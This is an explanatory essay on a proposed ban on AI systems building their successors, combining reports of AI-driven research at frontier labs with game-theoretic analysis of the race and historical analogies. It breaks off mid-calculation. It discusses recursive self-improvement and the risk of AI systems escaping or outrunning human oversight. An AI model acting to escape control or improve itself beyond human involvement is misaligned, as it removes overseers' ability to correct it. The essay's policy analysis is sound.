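# A Ban on AI Systems Building Their Successors as a Way to Restrain the AI Race

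## What would be banned, and the competition the ban is meant to restrain

AI companies increasingly use their own AI systems to build the next ones. A ban on AI systems building their successors would forbid some or all of that work through national law, a treaty or a pact among the companies. Most people who call for such a ban fear that humans will lose the ability to oversee systems that other systems have designed. Another argument is that a ban could serve the developers' own interests. Frontier developers, meaning the companies and state bodies that build AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached, compete closely, and the heads of several have said that they want to slow down together. If they mean it, a rule that binds all of them might leave each of them better off. That depends first on what the rule forbids, and proposals differ considerably.

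### A scale of AI involvement

AI-driven successor development means using an AI system to do the research and engineering that produces a more capable one. The work includes writing the code that trains a model, running experiments, checking results and choosing what to try next. An AI system can do a little of this or nearly all of it. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report by Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, divides the company's own history into stages. Until 2023 its staff wrote code by hand. Chatbots then supplied short snippets, which people copied into their editors. From 2025 coding agents, which carry out a task over many steps, wrote and edited whole files. Anthropic's agents now run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, which the report calls "closing the loop" and leaves undated ("20XX?"), agents build and train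 models themselves.

For the purposes of a ban, three points on this scale matter:

- **Code assistance.** A person decides what to build, and an AI system writes much of it.
- **AI-led research under supervision.** An AI system plans and carries out a piece of research, while people set the priorities, watch the work and can stop it.
- **Full recursive self-improvement.** An AI system designs and builds its successor with no human involvement, and the successor does the same. This is the limiting case. Each gain in ability goes straight into the work that produces the next gain.

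People use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) sometimes for the top of the scale and sometimes for any feedback from AI into AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that the use of AI to build its own successors was already creating the beginnings of recursive self-improvement, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Two months later he wrote that AI models could not yet build their successors autonomously. The two statements are consistent because he was describing the middle of the scale in September and the top of it in November, but a law against "RSI" would need to specify which of the two it forbids.

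### How far practice had moved by late 2026

Most of the published figures come from the companies themselves. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* cites Anthropic's June report, which said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's engineers were also producing about eight times as much code as they did before coding agents. Anthropic conceded that this number "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", as the technology news site The Decoder noted. When the company surveyed 130 employees in March 2026, the median respondent estimated a fourfold boost from its model Mythos Preview, and Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower.

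Writing eight times as much code certainly does not mean doing eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, tried to estimate what the code figure implies for a researcher's total output. He assumed that each line is as good and as terse as a line from before 2025, and all the standard economic models he applied put the gain from coding agents alone above two times. Others at METR disagree with his modelling. The assumption of equal quality seems doubtful for at least part of the period, since Anthropic reported that Claude's code was somewhat worse than human code in late 2025.

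The volume of code is a measure of assistance. Anthropic has published one figure meant to measure more than that: in September 2026 it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise this work. Anthropic reported the figure itself and used its own models to make the ratings. In the same month OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that take a few days, under human direction. OpenAI next aims to build an AI researcher able to advance deep learning by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

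The closest thing to an outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The judgment rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (METR's 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces the assessment's main conclusions.

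A faster pace can have causes other than AI help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used in training, was not the cause. It estimated, with much uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly as an assistant, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In informal polls, users of the newest internal model estimated that AI made them around twelve times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because a faster individual does not make a whole company faster by the same factor.

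The twofold figure is uncertain. The small blog Bot Mutiny, in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reported that other reasonable choices of analysis put the index estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, which may make the models look better than they are. METR made the estimate itself, but used data that Anthropic supplied and that the public mostly cannot see. Outsiders cannot test the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might have shown others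 how to go faster.

None of this amounts to full recursive self-improvement. McCandlish read METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic calls the missing ability "research taste", the judgment about which problems are worth working on. No one knows how long the gap will last. METR found no evidence of an obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress within twelve months, but it changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the assessment. Mowshowitz went much further, concluding from the same report that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

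The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, gave a similar warning in a letter of 29 November 2026. It wrote that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had become a much nearer prospect in the past few months. Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported. The Institute's staff believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI abilities could outrun people's capacity to oversee them. This is an expert judgment about a trend. The supporting measurements described in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* concern the length of cyber tasks that models complete alone, which is not a direct measure of their ability to do AI research.

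### The rules on offer

Scientists from China and the West proposed an early version of the rule in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. The signatories, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, put it in a short list of red lines. In September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, a group of civil-society organisations addressed the subject in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). The third proposal, from a developer, appears in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which names "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" as one of five principles for American legislation. Amodei favours a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which a developer may not use a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has begun a shorter trial of its own.

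| Proposal | What a developer may not do | For how long | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, 2024 | Let an AI system copy or improve itself, or create one of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance | No end date | Ban on the top of the scale |
| AI Safety Connect statement, September 2026 | Pass a common, independently verified threshold for recursive self-improvement, which governments have yet to set | Until developers can do it safely | Conditional ban above the threshold |
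| Legal waiting period that Amodei proposes, November 2026 | Use a new frontier model to make future frontier models more capable | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | Slows the process |
| Anthropic's own trial, November 2026 | Apply a model that advances the frontier to research on upcoming models | First 14 days after training | Slows the process; voluntary |

The Beijing wording requires both human approval and human assistance. Assistance is the stricter condition because it requires people to take some part in the work itself, whereas a manager can approve a training run with a signature. Everything that Anthropic and OpenAI describe doing today would seem to meet both conditions, so the rule forbids only a practice that nobody has yet achieved. It also sets no minimum for human assistance, so if a team's contribution to a new model shrank from months of work to an afternoon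 of review, its employer could still claim that the team had assisted.

The civil-society signatories asked governments to "limit" the practice, which is weaker than a prohibition, and did not say where the threshold should be. They objected that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and they wanted governments to turn these into a common limit that outsiders verify. Four days later, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), a statement for the Future of Life Institute, cited the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, in making a similar demand that countries press companies to limit recursive self-improvement at once, until researchers have made it safe. Under both proposals, someone would have to decide when it is safe. The AI Security Institute's letter found no reliable evidence that present safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, so a limit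 that lifts only on proof of safety could last a long time.

Amodei's waiting period is a different kind of rule. It gives people time to study each model before that model helps build the next, and he compared it to a control rod in a reactor. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes him calling full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". The wait would slow that process, but it doesn't by itself require any human to take part in the research once it ends, so another rule would be needed to keep AI from doing all of it. He also rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that companies can build it safely.

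The trial is narrower still because it covers only models that advance the frontier, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, and it exempts safety research. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026, about one every month or two. At that rate, a wait of 60 to 90 days would often keep a model out of capability research until its successor had finished training, while a 14-day wait would not.

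Some politicians want to ban a kind of AI system rather than a way of building one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright. Under such a law, a developer could automate every step of its research as long as the resulting systems stayed below the forbidden level, but it could not build superintelligence even with human researchers alone.

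How much AI involvement a ban forbids determines what companies would have to give up and how much of the competition it would affect. A ban only on full recursive self-improvement would not stop anything companies do today, so they should find it easy to accept, but it would leave the current competition in AI-assisted research as it is. A ban on all AI-driven successor development would cover even coding agents and stop work that Anthropic's engineers do every day. A ban on AI-led research that still allowed AI assistance would fall between these two, and its boundary would be the hardest to police.

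### Why a developer does not simply stop

Race pressure is the incentive to move faster than one thinks safe because rivals may get ahead. METR's estimates allow a rough measure of it. Suppose that two developers, A and B, are level, and that both use their best models for research and so advance at twice the old pace. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, a developer that stopped using it for research would fall back to about 1.2 times the old pace. Suppose A's managers stop because they decide that using AI this way is unsafe, while B's managers continue. After a year, A has made as much progress as would have taken 1.2 years at the old pace, and B has made two years' worth. B reached A's current position a little over seven months into the year, so A is nearly five months behind.

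With METR's low figure of 1.3 for the overall acceleration, the same arithmetic gives a lag of about two months, and with its high figure of 3, more than six. This assumes that B gets as much help from AI as Anthropic does, and that the help does not grow during the year. If it grew, A would fall further behind. A developer that set aside only its newest model and kept using the older ones would lose less. Still, the middle estimate is large compared with the gaps between leading American developers, which are rarely more than a few months, according to Amodei's account as relayed by Freedom Bunker. A leading company that held back for a year could therefore lose its lead.

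A company that falls behind loses customers, staff and investors. It may also lose influence, which matters to managers whether or not they care about safety. Amodei's theory of how Anthropic does good is that careful practices at one company encourage its competitors to adopt the same practices, and he wrote that this works better for the company in the lead. A cautious developer who shares that view has a moral reason to keep up.

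Events in the autumn of 2026 resembled this case in part. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first long stage of training, by at least six weeks, while Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. But Anthropic went on using Claude in its research, and one can tell little from a run of releases about how Google does its own. The gap between the 14 days that Anthropic imposed on itself and the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone may be more telling. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters account in The Straits Times, attributed the gap to the pressure on AI companies to keep pace. One would expect such a gap from a company that would accept a longer wait if its rivals had to accept it too, but also from one that finds long waits easier to recommend than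 to keep.

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for one party by that party's own standards, including profit, standing and danger. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. Each developer either restrains itself, meaning it does not use AI to develop successors, or races.

| | B restrains | B races |
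|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| **A races** | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A *best response* is the choice that gives a party its highest payoff, given what the other party does. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B holds back, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. A's best response is therefore to race in either case, and because B faces the same payoffs, so is B's. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which each party is making its best response to the others, so none can gain by changing its choice alone. The only equilibrium here is for both to race, which gives each of them 2, although each would get 6 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing whatever the other does, yet all do worse than if all had held back.

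Suppose that winning the race alone is worth 4 instead of 8, because the winner also has to live with a system that it may not be able to control. Racing is still the best response to a rival that races. But against a rival that holds back, A now gets 6 by holding back and only 4 by racing. There are two equilibria, one in which both race and one in which both hold back, and which one occurs depends on what each developer expects of the other. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The companies describe something like it when they say publicly that they would slow down if the others did. Seeing them all race would not show whether this is true, because in both versions of the game a developer that expects its rivals to race will race too.

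## How a ban could serve the developers it binds

A developer that races only because it expects its rivals to race would gain from anything that made all of them stop together. A ban with penalties might do that. The argument that it would has five steps:

1. Each developer would rather have every developer abstain from AI-driven successor development than have every developer race.
2. Each will nevertheless race if it expects the others to.
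3. No promise that one developer makes by itself changes this.
4. A ban changes it, provided that the expected penalty for racing is large enough to make abstaining the better choice.
5. Each developer can therefore rationally want a law that binds it, as long as the law binds the others too.

A ban on AI systems building their successors could help a developer in a race, because it takes the same option away from its rivals. The more familiar view is that a ban can only hurt the companies under it, since a company that didn't want to use the option could have declined it without a law. That reasoning holds only for a company whose results don't depend on anyone else's choices.

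### What each outcome is worth

A model with two developers, A and B, shows how much difference that makes. Its numbers are invented for illustration and replace the simpler ones in the earlier table. Suppose that getting ahead is worth 10. If both race, each can expect half of that, 5. If both hold back, each gets 4, because slower research brings in less. Racing also risks a disaster, such as a system escaping human control, in which each developer loses 20 no matter whose system caused it. The probability of a disaster is 0.2 if both race, 0.15 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Multiplying the probability by the loss gives each developer an expected loss of 4 if both race and 3 if only one does.

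When both race, each gets 5 − 4 = 1. If only one developer races, it gets 10 − 3 = 7. The other gets 0 − 3 = −3, because it has no lead and still bears the danger.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −3, B gets 7 |
| **A races** | A gets 7, B gets −3 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both developers prefer mutual restraint (4) to a mutual race (1), as premise 1 requires. If the rival races, each prefers racing (1) to holding back (−3), as premise 2 requires. Each also prefers racing (7) to holding back (4) if the rival holds back, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Premise 2 would also hold in an assurance game.

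An effective ban binds B as well as A, so it moves both from racing, where A gets 1, to holding back, where A gets 4. A should be willing to put up with inspections and other burdens worth up to 3 in exchange. The ban looks like only a loss to someone who compares A's payoffs while holding B's choice fixed. In that comparison, giving up the race takes A from 7 to 4 if B holds back and from 1 to −3 if B races.

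This gain comes entirely from the lower risk of disaster. If disaster were impossible, two racing developers would get 5 each and the ban would leave them worse off, so a developer that thinks disaster is unlikely can reject the argument at its first step.

### Why one developer's promise is not enough

Giving up a choice can be an advantage even without a law. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Once the seller knows about the bet, the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet is a commitment device, an arrangement that penalizes or prevents a later choice so that others can rely on a party not to make it.

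A binding commitment helps the buyer because the seller's best reply is to give way. But if developer A binds itself to hold back, B still does better by racing, however firm A's commitment is. B then takes the lead, and A ends up with −3 instead of the 1 it would have had by racing too.

A and B each need a promise from the other. Schelling treated the ability to make a believable promise as an asset. He noted that one of the legal privileges of a corporation is the "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract. He contrasted this with a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him but has no way to make the promise binding, so the kidnapper may not release him even though both want it.

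Schelling's analysis of such games also shows that premise 3 is a little too strong. Suppose A makes an enforceable promise to do whatever B does, and B must choose first, where A can see the choice. B gets 4 by holding back and 1 by racing, so B holds back, and only one developer needs to make a promise. If the two must choose at the same time, both need to be able to make enforceable promises. AI research is closer to simultaneous choice because it goes on continuously and mostly out of rivals' sight. A company can say publicly that it would slow down if others did, which is the right kind of conditional promise, but a rival that relied on it could not enforce it in court.

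Developers may be able to do without courts. Schelling described two parties who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, but who each fear that the other will cheat. If they pay in many small instalments, neither ever risks more than one instalment, and each has a reason to keep paying so that the other will. Developers could try something similar by keeping new models out of research for, say, a week, and lengthening the wait as trust grew. This would require them to see whether their rivals were doing the same, and to value continued cooperation more than a single head start. A developer that thought a few months' lead could settle the race for good would not value cooperation that much.

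### How large the penalty has to be

A ban adds a penalty to the payoff from racing. A developer deciding whether to comply with the ban weighs the *expected* penalty, *pF*, where *p* is the chance of detection and *F* is the size of the penalty. If B complies, A gains 3 by racing (7 instead of 4), so *pF* must exceed 3 to deter A. If B races, A gains 4 by racing (1 instead of −3), so *pF* must exceed 4.

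| Chance of detecting a breach | Penalty that deters racing if the rival complies | Penalty that deters racing if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | above 6 | above 8 |
| 25% | above 12 | above 16 |
| 10% | above 30 | above 40 |

If the expected penalty is above 4, holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does, and premise 4 holds without qualification. If it is between 3 and 4, the ban turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, so it works only if each developer expects the other to hold back.

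If the expected penalty is below 3, the ban harms both developers, because they keep racing and also pay penalties. With an expected penalty of 2, each gets 1 − 2 = −1, compared with 1 under no ban. A developer could therefore consistently support a strict ban and oppose a weak one, and its opposition to a particular bill would not show that it preferred to race.

If a penalty deters every developer, none of them pays it unless inspectors impose it by mistake. But when the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty needed is 30, which is three times the value of the lead and one and a half times the loss from a disaster. A company can't lose more than it has, so past some point raising the fine adds no deterrence and only better detection helps. The calculation assumes that a developer keeps its lead after inspectors catch it. A smaller penalty would be enough if they caught it early enough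 to stop the project.

### Binding everyone at once

Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) opens with a Newsweek report from 1969, after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from an opponent's stick. One player told the magazine that it was foolish to play without a helmet, but that he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". If the league made them do it, he said, they would all wear helmets "and nobody would mind". Green's teammate Don Awrey said he would start wearing one immediately, whatever anybody thought. Schelling added that viewers of the local television channel knew that Awrey did not wear a helmet. Awrey may well have meant what he said, but his statement was a poor predictor of what he would do while other players went without helmets.

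A column in the Taipei Times (2005) said that hockey players invariably skate without helmets when they are free to choose, yet almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret. A secret ballot is better evidence than an interview because players don't have to look brave when they vote. There is no comparable evidence for AI developers, whose statements about slowing down are public and may be meant partly for regulators and customers.

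Newsweek gave several reasons why players went without helmets. Many believed that a helmet would make them play worse, others feared ridicule, and the Chicago player Bobby Hull blamed vanity. What a rule has to do depends on the reason. A player who thinks a helmet slows him down would gain by taking his off while everyone else wore one, so the league would have to keep enforcing the rule. A player who fears only ridicule would need the rule just to get everyone started, because the ridicule stops once everyone wears a helmet. Schelling distinguished better outcomes that hold by themselves once people expect them from those that need coercion or an enforceable contract. The prisoner's dilemma above needs enforcement, while an assurance game needs only a coordination device, which is anything that leads several parties to expect, and so to choose, the same course.

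A rule can also change how people interpret an act. Schelling observed that a hockey player who chooses to wear a helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Similarly, investors may think an AI company that slows down alone is falling behind, but they might have less reason to think so if the law had slowed its rivals too.

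The helmet paper also makes the condition "as long as the law binds the others" more exact for cases with many parties. Schelling used *k* for the size of the smallest group whose members gain by restraining themselves together even if everyone else carries on as before. If *k* equals the total number of parties, only an agreement that includes everyone is worth joining. If it is smaller, a partial agreement can still benefit its members, although those who stay out do better still. In the two-developer model *k* is 2, because a developer that holds back alone gets −3. In Schelling's example of whaling, if enough ships hunt without limit, no group of the others can gain by holding back.

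The biologist Garrett Hardin gave the remedy its best-known name, "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Hardin described a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so every herdsman keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. The model of the AI race has the same structure, since a developer that races alone takes the whole lead while both developers bear the danger.

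Hardin's answer was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". His example was compulsory taxes, which people grumble about but accept because voluntary taxes would favour those without a conscience. Appealing to AI developers' sense of responsibility has the same weakness as voluntary taxes, since it slows the responsible developers and lets the rest take the lead. Coercion doesn't have to mean outright prohibition. Parking meters and fines let drivers stay as long as they like at a rising price, and an expected penalty works on a developer in much the same way.

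Hardin, however, asked for the agreement of a majority, whereas the argument claims that each developer has a reason to agree. A law could therefore meet Hardin's test even if one developer had no such reason and opposed it to the end. Most of the people whom an AI disaster would affect are also not developers. Schelling warned that people who want to organise their own restraint may be conspirators setting up a monopoly, in which case outsiders should hope that they fail.

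### The cigarette companies' offer

American cigarette makers once asked for permission to stop advertising on air together. MTSU's *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969* records that on 22 July 1969 Joseph Cullman III, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that the industry was willing to end all its television and radio advertising by September 1970. Cullman spoke for all nine manufacturers, according to Time's *Tobacco*, a report from that summer. They would stop earlier, at the end of 1969, if the broadcasters agreed. They also asked for protection from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, because broadcasters might sue them for acting together and claim triple damages. Congress then passed a law that took cigarette commercials off the air from 2 January 1971.

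Any one of the companies could have stopped advertising on its own without antitrust protection. They wanted to stop together, as one would expect if each feared losing customers to the others. There is also some evidence that the advertising was largely a contest over market share. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) found that cigarette advertising had no significant effect on total demand before or after the ban, but had stimulated competition between the companies before it. If that is right, much of the roughly $225 million a year they spent on broadcast commercials only offset one another's advertising, and they could all save that money if they all stopped.

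But the companies had other reasons to make the offer. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, had already threatened to ban cigarette commercials from the air. Both the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, promised to drop their own proposals if the industry's plan worked. In 1967, the FCC had also required broadcasters to carry one anti-smoking message for every three cigarette commercials. EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban* attributes a fall of nearly 7% in cigarette sales to these messages, and adds that the companies were ready to withdraw their commercials if the messages ended too.

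So the cigarette companies were choosing between withdrawing on agreed terms, which would help to silence their critics, and probably being banned on terms set by someone else. Their offer is therefore rather weak evidence that competitors want to be bound for the sake of mutual restraint alone. In 1979 the political scientist Gideon Doron called the cigarette law one of the "neater examples" of an industry using regulation for its own purposes. An AI developer might support a ban for similar reasons if it expected something stricter otherwise.

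Studies of the ban's effects mostly support him. *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (Eckard, 1991) compared several measures of competition before and after the ban and concluded that the ban had reduced competition. According to *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (Holak and Reddy, 1986), smokers became significantly more likely to stay with their usual brand because they no longer heard about new ones, so the ban could act as a barrier to new entrants. The evidence on profits is less clear, because economists who studied tobacco companies' share prices reached opposite conclusions.

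Researchers disagree about whether the ban benefited the public. *Cigarette Advertising and Public Policy* (Johnson, 1988) reports that the economist Hamilton examined the ban in the early 1970s and found no significant reduction in total demand for cigarettes. EBSCO reports that sales rose 4.1% from 1971 through 1973, though the end of the anti-smoking messages may explain part of the rise. *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking* (Tremblay and Tremblay, 1999) objects that earlier research overlooked prices. It argues that the ban weakened competition, which raised prices and so reduced smoking. If so, both the companies and public health could have gained, at the expense of people who went on smoking.

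A ban on AI-driven successor development could likewise protect established companies. A new developer with few researchers may depend more on AI labour than a large one does, and so would lose more from a ban. But the cigarette law restricted only advertising and left the dangerous product on sale, whereas this ban would restrict the activity its supporters think dangerous. If they are right about the danger, the public would benefit directly too.

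### Whether the race would move elsewhere

The companies' advertising spending after the ban suggests a serious objection. It fell sharply at first but passed its earlier level within five years, according to *The impact of advertising regulation on industry*, an article in the RAND Journal of Economics. Much of the money went into print. Robert Walker, the chairman of American Brands, had expected such a shift, and Time quoted him as saying that the battle for sales would "probably switch to other media". The major manufacturers spent $8.06 billion on advertising and promotion in 2021, including sales promotions such as coupons, according to the FTC.

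AI developers may gain little from a ban on one method of competing if they just switch to another. They could buy more computing power and hire more human researchers instead. If every developer did this, none would get ahead, and all would bear the expense. The new race might be dangerous too.

In the model, let *x* be what each developer spends on the substitutes, and let *d* be the probability of disaster that remains when both comply but compete by other means. Each then gets 4 − *x* − 20*d*. This is better than the 1 each gets from an open race as long as *x* + 20*d* is less than 3, so the objection succeeds only if the spending and the remaining risk are large enough to reach that threshold. If each developer spends 1 on substitutes and a 5% chance of disaster remains, each gets 2 and the ban is still worth having. If the remaining chance is 10%, each gets 1, no more than in an open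 race.

There is reason to think that a race for researchers and data centres would be slower than the present one. A company that can't advertise on television can buy magazine pages within weeks, and they do much the same job. AI developers would find it harder to switch, because experienced researchers take years to train and data centres need chips and electricity that developers can't buy quickly. A developer that fell back from twice the old pace to about 1.2 times, as in the earlier estimate from METR's figures, would have to speed up its remaining research by about two thirds to make up the loss.

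It would probably also be less dangerous, since adding human researchers and chips is not recursive self-improvement. The researchers could still build a system that is dangerous for other reasons, only later, so *d* would not be zero. A developer that had built up a large stock of chips under the ban would also have more to gain from breaking it, because it could run many more AI researchers on those chips.

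The benefit might also shrink over time. The RAND Journal article attributes 74% of the rise in cigarette advertising after the ban to competitive dynamics within the industry and 26% to learning, presumably as companies worked out how best to use the remaining media. AI developers would learn too, so a ban that slowed them considerably in its first year could have much less effect by its fifth.

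American legislators had tried to plan for such a shift. Their bill generally kept the FTC from acting on newspaper and magazine advertising for a time, but the Senate's version let it act sooner if the companies switched to print so heavily that it was a "gross abuse", according to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy. A ban on AI systems building their successors could include a similar trigger. For example, it could let a regulator cap the computing power used in training if developers began to expand it much faster than before. Large data centres are hard to hide, so the regulator would probably find this expansion easier to detect than the research practices the ban forbids.

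## When developers would prefer a ban, and when they would not

In the example of developers A and B, each loses 20 in a disaster, which is twice the value of a lead. That figure is invented, and the case for a ban depends heavily on it. The argument works only if developers prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race (premise 1) and race if they expect their rivals to (premise 2). Premise 1 fails if developers fear a disaster too little, and premise 2 fails if they fear it enough to stop even when their rivals race.

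### How the cost of a disaster changes the game

Let *L* be the loss each developer suffers in a disaster. The other invented numbers stay the same. If both race, each gets 5 − 0.2*L*. If only one races, it gets 10 − 0.15*L* and the other gets −0.15*L*. If neither races, each still gets 4.

Each developer gets 4 under mutual restraint and 5 − 0.2*L* in a mutual race, so mutual restraint is better once *L* is above 5. If the rival holds back, a developer gets 10 − 0.15*L* by racing and 4 by holding back, so holding back is better once *L* is above 40. If the rival races, a developer gets 5 − 0.2*L* by racing and −0.15*L* by holding back, so holding back is better only once *L* is above 100.

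| Loss from a disaster (*L*) | Best reply to a rival that holds back | Best reply to a rival that races | Game | What a ban would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Race | Race | Both prefer the race | Harm both, so neither wants it |
| 5 to 40 | Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma | Help both, if someone enforces it |
| 40 to 100 | Hold back | Race | Assurance game | Help both, perhaps through trust alone |
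| Above 100 | Hold back | Hold back | Each abstains anyway | Add nothing |

The argument for a ban therefore works when the loss from a disaster, *L*, is between half and ten times the value of a lead. The loss is always multiplied by its probability, so halving all the probabilities has the same effect as halving *L*.

A developer's preference also depends on whose losses it counts. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that lose only their future profits in a disaster, and note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted any of society's losses. A company can lose no more than it is worth. If most of its worth is the prospect of getting ahead, its loss cannot reach four times the value of a lead, the threshold for an assurance game. Managers who care only about profit are therefore probably in a prisoner's dilemma at best,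 while those who also count their own lives and other people's could be in an assurance game.

### How much danger one racer creates alone

In the calculations so far, a developer racing alone creates a danger of 0.15, three quarters of the 0.2 that two create. Suppose instead that it creates 0.1, so that each racer adds the same amount. Holding back is then the best reply to a racing rival when *L* is above 50, but the best reply to a restrained rival only when *L* is above 60.

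When *L* is between 50 and 60, each developer wants to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. At *L* = 55, a developer gets 4.5 by racing alone, 4 if both hold back, −5.5 by holding back while the other races, and −6 if both race.

Premise 2 fails here, since a developer that is sure its rival will race does better to stop. A ban can still appeal to both developers. To prefer the gamble of racing to the ban's guaranteed payoff of 4, a developer would have to be more than 95% sure that its rival would stop. But each developer has a reason to make its own racing look unstoppable, for instance by publicly signing very large contracts for chips. As with Schelling's house buyer, committing in advance helps when the other side's best reply is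 to give in. If both developers commit to racing, they both race, so a ban would be easier to agree on before they commit.

At the other extreme, suppose that a lone racer creates the full 0.2 chance of disaster. A developer facing a racing rival then gets 5 − 0.2*L* by racing and −0.2*L* by holding back. The disaster is equally likely either way, so racing is better by 5 however large *L* is, and the developer would never stop while its rival races. Above *L* = 30, it would stop if its rival did.

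When there are many developers, the real situation may be close to this, because one company's withdrawal would do little to reduce the total danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models such a race with two identical players but acknowledges that private developers and smaller states may also be in it. The case in which everyone abstains without being asked is probably the least realistic of the four.

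### Developers who disagree about the danger

Developers may be playing different games. Suppose that A puts the loss from a disaster at 60 and B puts it at 20. A would hold back if B did, but B does better by racing no matter what A does. A can work this out, so A races too. Better communication wouldn't help, because A is right to distrust B. An enforced ban would help, and both would want it, because by their own estimates it would raise A's payoff from −7 to 4 and B's from 1 to 4.

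If B estimates the loss at only 3, it expects 4.4 from the race and opposes the ban. The claim that the ban benefits every developer it binds would then be false, unless the other developers compensated B.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this problem the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor may determine the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. Several belonged to people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of the programmes could not compete with a frontier developer, but the survey suggests that agreement about the danger would be hard to reach even if the leading companies shared one view.

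### How much trust is enough

In an assurance game, the right choice depends on how likely the others are to hold back. Take *L* = 60. Mutual restraint gives 4, racing alone gives 1, holding back alone gives −9 and a mutual race gives −7. If *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, then:

- holding back is worth 4*q* − 9(1 − *q*) = 13*q* − 9
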